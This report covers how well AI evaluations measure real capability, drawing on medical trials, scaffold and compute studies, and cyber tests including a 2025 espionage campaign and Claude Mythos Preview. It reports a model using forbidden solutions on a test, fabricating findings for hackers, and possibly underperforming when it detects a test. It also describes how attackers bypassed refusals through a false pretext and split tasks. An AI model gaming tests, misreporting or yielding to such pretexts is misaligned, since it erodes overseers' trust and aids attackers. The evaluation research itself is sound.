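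The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 86%. Probability explains much of this drop. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. A score of 97% therefore overstates how much a user can rely on the model for a long series of unchecked steps.

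Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed the questions that the models always answered correctly, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy tasks in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text should expect fewer errors of this kind.

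The top five models all scored 100% on a looser measure that required only some success within each family of questions, so they usually had the relevant skill but did not apply it every time. Because the questions in a family differ slightly, this doesn't prove that the models could answer every question.

How much a model's reliability matters depends on what the user needs. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. Someone who can make ten attempts and easily recognise a success has a 97% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A business that needs four successes in a row has a chance of less than 1%. The same model could be useless to that business but dangerous when used by a patient attacker. Unreliable results in ordinary use are therefore a poor reason to remove safeguards against misuse.

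### Medical answers that people could not use

A medical trial at the University of Oxford showed an especially wide gap between a model's knowledge and its benefit to users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or, in a control group, any source they would normally use. Most of the control group searched the web or visited a website they trusted.

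When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The gap was much smaller for deciding how urgently someone needed care. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

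The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a longer list had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the conversations show that information was also lost in both directions between participants and the model.

Participants often left out important details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant began with incomplete information, and only seven of those 16 participants later added the missing details. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one person who mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the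 conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full description.

Participants left much of what the models got right out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

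Two common kinds of pre-release test would not have predicted these results. On questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well in different situations than real people did. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore misjudge both how well it works and where it fails.

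A test can also be unrealistic in ways that make a model look worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot on how urgently patients needed care, and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from only four cases, each presented in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave similar questions to other models. On an asthma case they wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the correct letter in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

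Free answers do not necessarily measure a model's ability better than multiple choice does. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's 60 cases, free answers to messages written as a patient might write them scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8% for the original multiple-choice format. Some of the difference arose because conditional answers, such as "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse", were hard to fit into one of four categories. The effect of the format depends on the case and the model, so no standard correction can turn a test score into an estimate of performance in use.

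A later, much larger study suggests that chatbots can recover much of the information that patients leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. Users led the conversation in one version, while the other four gathered more information through follow-up questions or a longer conversation, much as Bean had recommended after the Oxford trial. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version, judged against diagnoses that participants reported from their own clinicians. The chatbot's top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases when it worked from standard medical questions, and in 72% when it chose its own questions.

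The five versions gave the model different instructions, so the user-led version's poorer results did not reflect a lack of ability to interview patients. The model had the capability to gather the missing details but too little propensity to do so without special instructions. The Oxford models were older, and the trial did not test whether better instructions would have helped them too.

However, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not whether people drew the right conclusion from it. A person who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor. Their study therefore addresses the concern the Oxford trial raised about missing information, but not its finding that people often failed to use correct suggestions.

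People with medical training may find that second step easier. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease. Students with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right, and none of those without one did. The models and cases differed from those in the Oxford study, so the better results can't be attributed entirely to training. Still, the public's poor results are weak evidence about what a trained person could do with a model.

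## Tests that understated a model: tools, compute and effort

A test can also understate a model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a given test and its score with better elicitation. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that better tools, prompts and scaffolds could greatly improve a finished model without expensive retraining. Recent experiments on much stronger models give a better idea of how large the gap can be.

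### One model with two scaffolds

In February 2026, Anthropic reported how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic when an AI model runs. The model's best attempt made the kernel 190 times as fast with the company's standard scaffold, and it reached 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one. By that estimate, changing the scaffold raised the model's result from the equivalent of just under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40.

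Judged by the standard score alone, Opus 4.6 would have looked worse at this task than Opus 4.5, which had reached 252. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 399 at best with the standard scaffold, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). On this task, the experimental scaffold helped Opus 4.6 about as much as replacing it with the stronger model would have.

These are the best results from 30 runs of each test, so luck may explain some of the differences. But none of the 30 runs with the standard scaffold came close to a 427-fold speedup, which Anthropic took as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, had limited the score. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. It does not connect those solutions to the 427-fold result, but they are a reason to check very large speedups before crediting them to the model's skill.

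The company later found a mistake in the same set of tests. The software had limited every model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word), even for models that could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and said the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions. The new scores were almost identical to the old ones. The error in time-series forecasting, for example, fell from 5.86 to 5.8, still above the 5.3 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

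Even a larger change would probably have made little difference, because Opus 4.6 already scored above most of the thresholds Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of skill. An error that lowers scores matters most when a model falls just short of a threshold. Opus 4.6 did so on a separate set of 45 hard software problems, solving 21.24 on average against a threshold of 22.5.

Some errors are so severe that the score contains no information about the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security test that limited answers to five tokens. The service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions produced error messages. The scoring program looked for the letters A to D in those messages and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

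### Larger computing budgets

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular examined this limit. They gave older and newer models private cybersecurity tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. When a model's context window filled up, the software replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary so the model could continue.

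According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

AISI shows why the token budget matters with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report a success rate of about 17%. If the trend continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million. A company with a capability threshold of 25% would reach a different decision depending on its token budget.

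Larger budgets don't always help so much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on a set of security tasks. AISI writes that many models used to stop improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A budget large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

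AISI's researchers then ran a larger experiment covering other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model made ten long attempts at each task. The software told the model whether each submitted answer was correct in five of these attempts but not in the other five. The table shows the models' average gain in percentage points from raising the usual token limit, and from dividing the higher budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

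| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from higher limit | Gain from dividing it among ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
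| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual limits are already high. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The large average gain in mathematics is uncertain because it varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems.

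### Repeated attempts

Extra attempts helped on all five benchmarks, but how much they would help a user depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more answers within the same run added 25 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether each was right, but only 9 points without that feedback.

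The 28-point gain on HealthBench probably overstates how much ten attempts would help a patient, because a patient who receives ten different diagnoses doesn't automatically get this kind of feedback, whereas someone trying to break into a computer does. The standard was also fairly easy, since for this comparison the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1, the median across all runs.

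Dividing the budget helped newer models less. In mathematics, three of the four newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. These models can make better use of a long run, so a tester who relies on many short runs may increasingly underestimate them.

### Scaffolds

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models 139 questions that required searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and action, one that wrote a plan before carrying it out, and one in which the model acted as planner, worker and reviewer. Starace published his predictions before collecting the data.

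The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

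Comparisons of coding scaffolds have generally found that the scaffold affects token use more than success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points but the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But one of the models, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and half as many with another.

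A scaffold that uses many tokens can still lower a model's score if the test has a low token limit. Suppose a model needs 1.5 million tokens to complete a task with one scaffold and 3 million with another. If the test allows 2 million, the model succeeds with the first scaffold and fails with the second, although it would succeed with both if the limit were 3 million.

The best scaffold for one test may offer no advantage on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Yet METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did not give the same model a longer time horizon than METR's own scaffolds did. It is therefore sensible to include a company's commercial product in a test, but doing so does not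 guarantee the highest score.

These results suggest that switching between competent scaffolds usually makes a modest difference, and that large gaps appear when one scaffold lacks something the task requires. Testers may not know what is missing until someone builds a better scaffold, as Anthropic did for its kernel test.

### Further training

All of these studies left the models unchanged, so they don't show how much further training would add. Outside testers often can't examine this, because they would need a copy of the model or special access from its developer. Developers do test versions trained without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" models. This prevents refusals from hiding an ability, but it is different from training a model to get better at the dangerous task. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can attempt that further training, so a test that leaves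 it out is weaker evidence about a model with published weights than about one whose developer keeps the weights private.

### How much effort is enough

Testers could always try harder, so they need a rule for when to stop. In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed matching the effort of a motivated bad actor. This gives testers a finite target and fits the test's purpose, which is to find out what someone could do with the model rather than what it could do under ideal conditions.

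The rule is hard to apply because testers have to guess how much a bad actor would spend. Irregular's measure, cost per success, can help. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10. If 30% of such runs succeed, each success costs about $33, which even an amateur can afford. If only 1% succeed, each success costs about $1,000, which would still be trivial for a criminal group that expected to steal millions.

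Time is a more serious problem. Testers may have only weeks before a release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can use scaffolds invented after the tests. Even if a company's tests match what it thinks bad actors can do today, they can understate what those actors will be able to do with the model six months later.

Testers can at least check whether a score is still rising when they stop. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

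growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If the score rises from 40% to 43% when the budget doubles, the result is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. An attacker with ten times the testers' budget might therefore do considerably better. By this measure, all ten models that took AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on longer simulated attacks. In results that McFadyen and colleagues reported for a newer version of the model on one such attack, the score levelled off within that budget, at a high level but short of the maximum.

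A model's scores can stop rising with more compute before the model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, increasing the budget for a single run from 16,000 tokens to 10 million barely improved the results, but dividing the budget among ten runs raised the share of satisfactory answers from 50% to 78%. Scores can also level off because of a time limit or a poor summary of earlier work, or because a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

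No test can show that elicitation is complete, because testers can only compare the methods they have tried. Each failed method makes a hidden ability less likely, but only to the extent that it differs from those already tried. Thirty more runs with Anthropic's standard scaffold would have been much less informative than one run with the new scaffold.

Some tests deliberately keep the token budget low. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons in cybersecurity, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often on its tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing one model with the next, but a company should not use the result as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

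### Papers that leave out the model's settings

Readers can correct for weak elicitation only if they know how the researchers ran the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often academic papers report this. Among 112,303 search results dated between January 2022 and April 2026, they identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

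Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full gave the date of the test. Among those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader of such an abstract may read that AI cannot diagnose a disease and never learn that the researchers used a small, cheap model without web access.

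Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the tested models with the best ones available at the time, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure depends on estimated test dates for most of the papers. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model in the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. Those papers may have been more careful in other ways, but the difference is large enough to make the size of the overall gap uncertain.

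The audit suggests a simple explanation for some conflicts between research and usage data. If a paper describes an old model without tools and a company's records describe a new one with web search, both can be accurate. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so the audit does not show that the audited papers' conclusions are wrong.

### What users found that testers had missed

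Users can help close the elicitation gap because there are so many of them. Suppose only one in 10,000 phrasings of a request brings out some ability. A team that tries 200 phrasings has about a 2% chance of finding one that works. If a million users each try one phrasing, about 100 will succeed.

In one documented example, the research organisation Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.4, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Epoch tried it on a collection it maintains of unsolved mathematics problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved none of them. It made some new observations about one problem, but the mathematician who had contributed that problem considered them fairly uninteresting.

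Two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then got the same model to solve one of the problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* explains that the problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to solve it themselves. The task was to construct hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that are as large as possible without having a certain property. Brian had guessed that an expert would need one to three months. He confirmed the solution, and a third user got a solution from a model soon afterward.

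After finishing a new scaffold, Epoch tested whether human help explained this success by giving the problem to several models without the users' guidance. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in one of four. At least three models therefore had the ability, and the earlier failure was a poor indicator of it. Even with a good scaffold, a single attempt has a 50% chance of missing an ability that a model shows in half its attempts.

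Three older models each failed all four of their attempts. This is weak evidence that they lacked the ability, since a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would fail four times in a row 32% of the time.

The example has limited importance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch removed the problem from its collection in July 2026 because it had judged the problem not notable enough. Barreto was also not a typical user. He expected to join OpenAI's science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The discovery is better evidence that skilled outsiders can find what testers miss than that casual users can.

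That article also reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in about 80 minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics. Epoch's earlier result of zero gave little reason to expect this success either.

People publicise successes like these far more often than failures, so published cases don't show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to measure this by giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two. This rate doesn't apply to open problems in general, because the researchers chose only problems still unsolved in August 2026, after mathematicians and AI users had already solved many of the easier ones.

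A company's logs would not necessarily have revealed the hypergraph solution. Barreto and Price knew the problem was open, and a program and the problem's author could both check the answer, but an automatic summary of the conversation might have recorded only that someone asked for help with mathematics. To learn about new abilities from its logs, a company needs to look for unusual successes, have experts verify them, and then repeat them under controlled conditions, as Epoch did. It can then include the users' prompts and tools in the next model's tests.

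Even then, telemetry will mostly show what people can do with ordinary effort. Few users use 50 million tokens on one task or build a scaffold for a single problem. Those who do so to attack someone have good reason to hide it, or to use a model whose developer keeps no records.

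## Cyberattack skill: a 2025 espionage campaign and the 2026 pre-release tests

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, although its tests of the models then available had not suggested a severe danger. In early 2026, the first warning came from tests instead. They showed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at attacking software that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public.

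### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

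The hackers built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools. It divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as searching networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including moving from searching a network to breaking into it and choosing what data to keep. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

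Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the login details it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often the attacks succeeded. If "a handful" means five, the hackers got into about one target in six. The share is also uncertain, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests and could see only what the hackers did with Claude. Its logs don't include any work done with other software, or after the hackers handed their access to other teams, so people may have done more than the 10% to 20% that Anthropic estimates.

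### What Anthropic's tests had found

Anthropic's report does not name the model the hackers used. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had been available since May 2025, and Opus 4.1 since August. In the system card describing its tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Four challenges involved networks of several machines and came closer to a real attack. With 30 attempts at each, Opus 4 solved two and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic also gave Opus 4 a specialised attack scaffold and tested it on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. It reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model but gave no scores, and it did not test Sonnet 4 on these networks.

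According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company ran only some of its cybersecurity tests on Opus 4.1, used no human testers for its assessment of dangerous capabilities, and did not ask government partners to test the model again. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Anthropic considered the improvement too small to require more testing.

In its May system card, the company described a scenario much like the attack that followed, in which elite hackers use a model to run many more operations in parallel, possibly with a scaffold designed by experts. But its safety policy set no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so no score on these tests would automatically have led to stronger safeguards.

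The campaign conflicts most clearly with the tests of a slightly later model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* came out in late September 2025, about two weeks after the company detected the campaign. The card reports red teamers' feedback that Sonnet 4.5 was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as Opus 4.1 on almost every cybersecurity test, and hackers had just used an earlier model for most of the work in the campaign.

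### How the hackers made up for the model's weaknesses

The red teamers may have been right about what Sonnet 4.5 could do alone. The hackers did not need a model that could manage a whole attack, because their scaffold and their own decisions made up for some of its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which describes tests with the security company Pattern Labs, found that the Claude 4 models had trouble keeping to a long plan when they met unexpected obstacles. The hackers' scaffold kept track of each attack, moved it from one stage to the next and collected the results. The hackers could also stop an attack that was going wrong before Claude built on its mistakes.

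The choice of targets probably helped too. In the tests for Sonnet 4.5, the model obtained important data from some simulated networks, but no Claude model obtained any from five others. Anthropic took those failures as a sign of a "critical gap" that greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe. But the difficulty of a simulated network is fixed, while hackers can try many organisations and concentrate on the weakest.

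Suppose a model can break into one network in six and none of the others. Hackers who use it on 30 networks will break into five on average. A tester who picks five networks at random has a 40% chance of choosing none that the model can break into ((5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40). In that case, more attempts on the same five networks would not reveal the ability.

Anthropic had designed the tests mainly to detect catastrophic risk, and a campaign with a handful of successful break-ins does not prove that Anthropic misjudged that risk. But the campaign does show that a model's failure to complete an attack alone is poor evidence of how much it can help a skilled team. A trial comparing experts with and without the model would have measured that help more directly. Anthropic had warned in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that better scaffolds, more tokens and repeated attempts might together reveal a "sizable overhang"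 in cybersecurity skill.

The campaign also exposed a weakness in Claude's safeguards. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by telling it a false story and dividing up the work. The capability tests could not measure how well refusals would hold up against a determined attacker, because refusals had not lowered the models' scores. In response to the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, improved the programs that detect cyberattacks and started work on a system for earlier detection.

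### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security experts doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. CyberScoop reported criticism from the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who pointed out that the techniques were already in common use and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems). Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Other researchers said that in their experience AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

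Anthropic's report supports part of this criticism. It says the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard tools and developed little that was technically new, but Anthropic sees this as a reason for concern, because other groups could copy the method. Anthropic also says it gave information to the authorities and, where appropriate, to affected organisations. That may have helped the victims, but it does not let outsiders check how much of the work Claude did.

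These objections are mostly about how new and how autonomous the attacks were. They give little reason to doubt that hackers used Claude to break into some organisations, but they are a good reason not to treat the 80% to 90% figure as a measurement.

The division of labour in the 2025 campaign also appears in later usage data. In most of the operations described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026), AI carried out or coordinated attacks while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. However, this evidence comes from the same company, which can describe only the operations it catches, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

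### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. By then, most of the company's older cybersecurity tests were too easy to be useful. The model solved each of the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from one public benchmark in all ten attempts, so the company turned to real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about. A model can't have memorised such a flaw from its training data, so finding one is good evidence of skill.

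Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and by morning had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

The most striking comparison with an earlier model used browser flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed in a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The difference in skill was large, but these numbers exaggerate how many flaws the new model could exploit, because almost all of its successes relied on the same two. When Anthropic removed those two and reran the test, it found that Mythos Preview could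 exploit four different flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out some of the full browser's protections.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, although its safety policy did not require this. Instead, it started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

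### What the UK AI Security Institute found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent evaluation by AISI, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed every attempt on a second network, which simulated the control systems of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

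The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI later received a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. A company can therefore make a model considerably more capable after outside testers examine it, without renaming it.

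### Why early comparisons disagreed

The two versions caused some confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's first attack in three of ten attempts, so some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were also close to saturated, which hid the difference.

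AISI's results alone are weak evidence that the model improved between the two versions. A model that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 27% chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts and a 26% chance of six or more, so chance alone could produce both scores on the first network. Epoch's comparison is stronger evidence because it combined about fifteen benchmarks, including new and harder ones. Epoch estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cybersecurity skill, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

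The new benchmarks mostly measured the ability to exploit known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), explains that no public test of this ability was hard enough when the company announced Mythos Preview. One of the new tests used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who designed the test checked the results.

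### What use by Glasswing partners added

Partners' experience confirmed that the model could find many real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

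Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gave a better idea of how accurate Mythos Preview was. Security experts, almost all from six independent companies, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

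This was less favourable than the evidence from April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second check covered only flaws that the model had rated as serious. But applying the 89% figure to such flaws would have overestimated how many were actually serious.

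Partners' use of Mythos Preview did not show how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that after the programme began, the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much more searching.

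Mythos Preview's search of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was less impressive. Experts had already examined curl's code many times, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result supports Epoch's view that the model's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. Epoch also thinks the model was better at judging which flaws mattered and at avoiding false alarms, which saves people time.

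The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details and for how few of the flaws had been fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance counted fixes for only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by 22 May.

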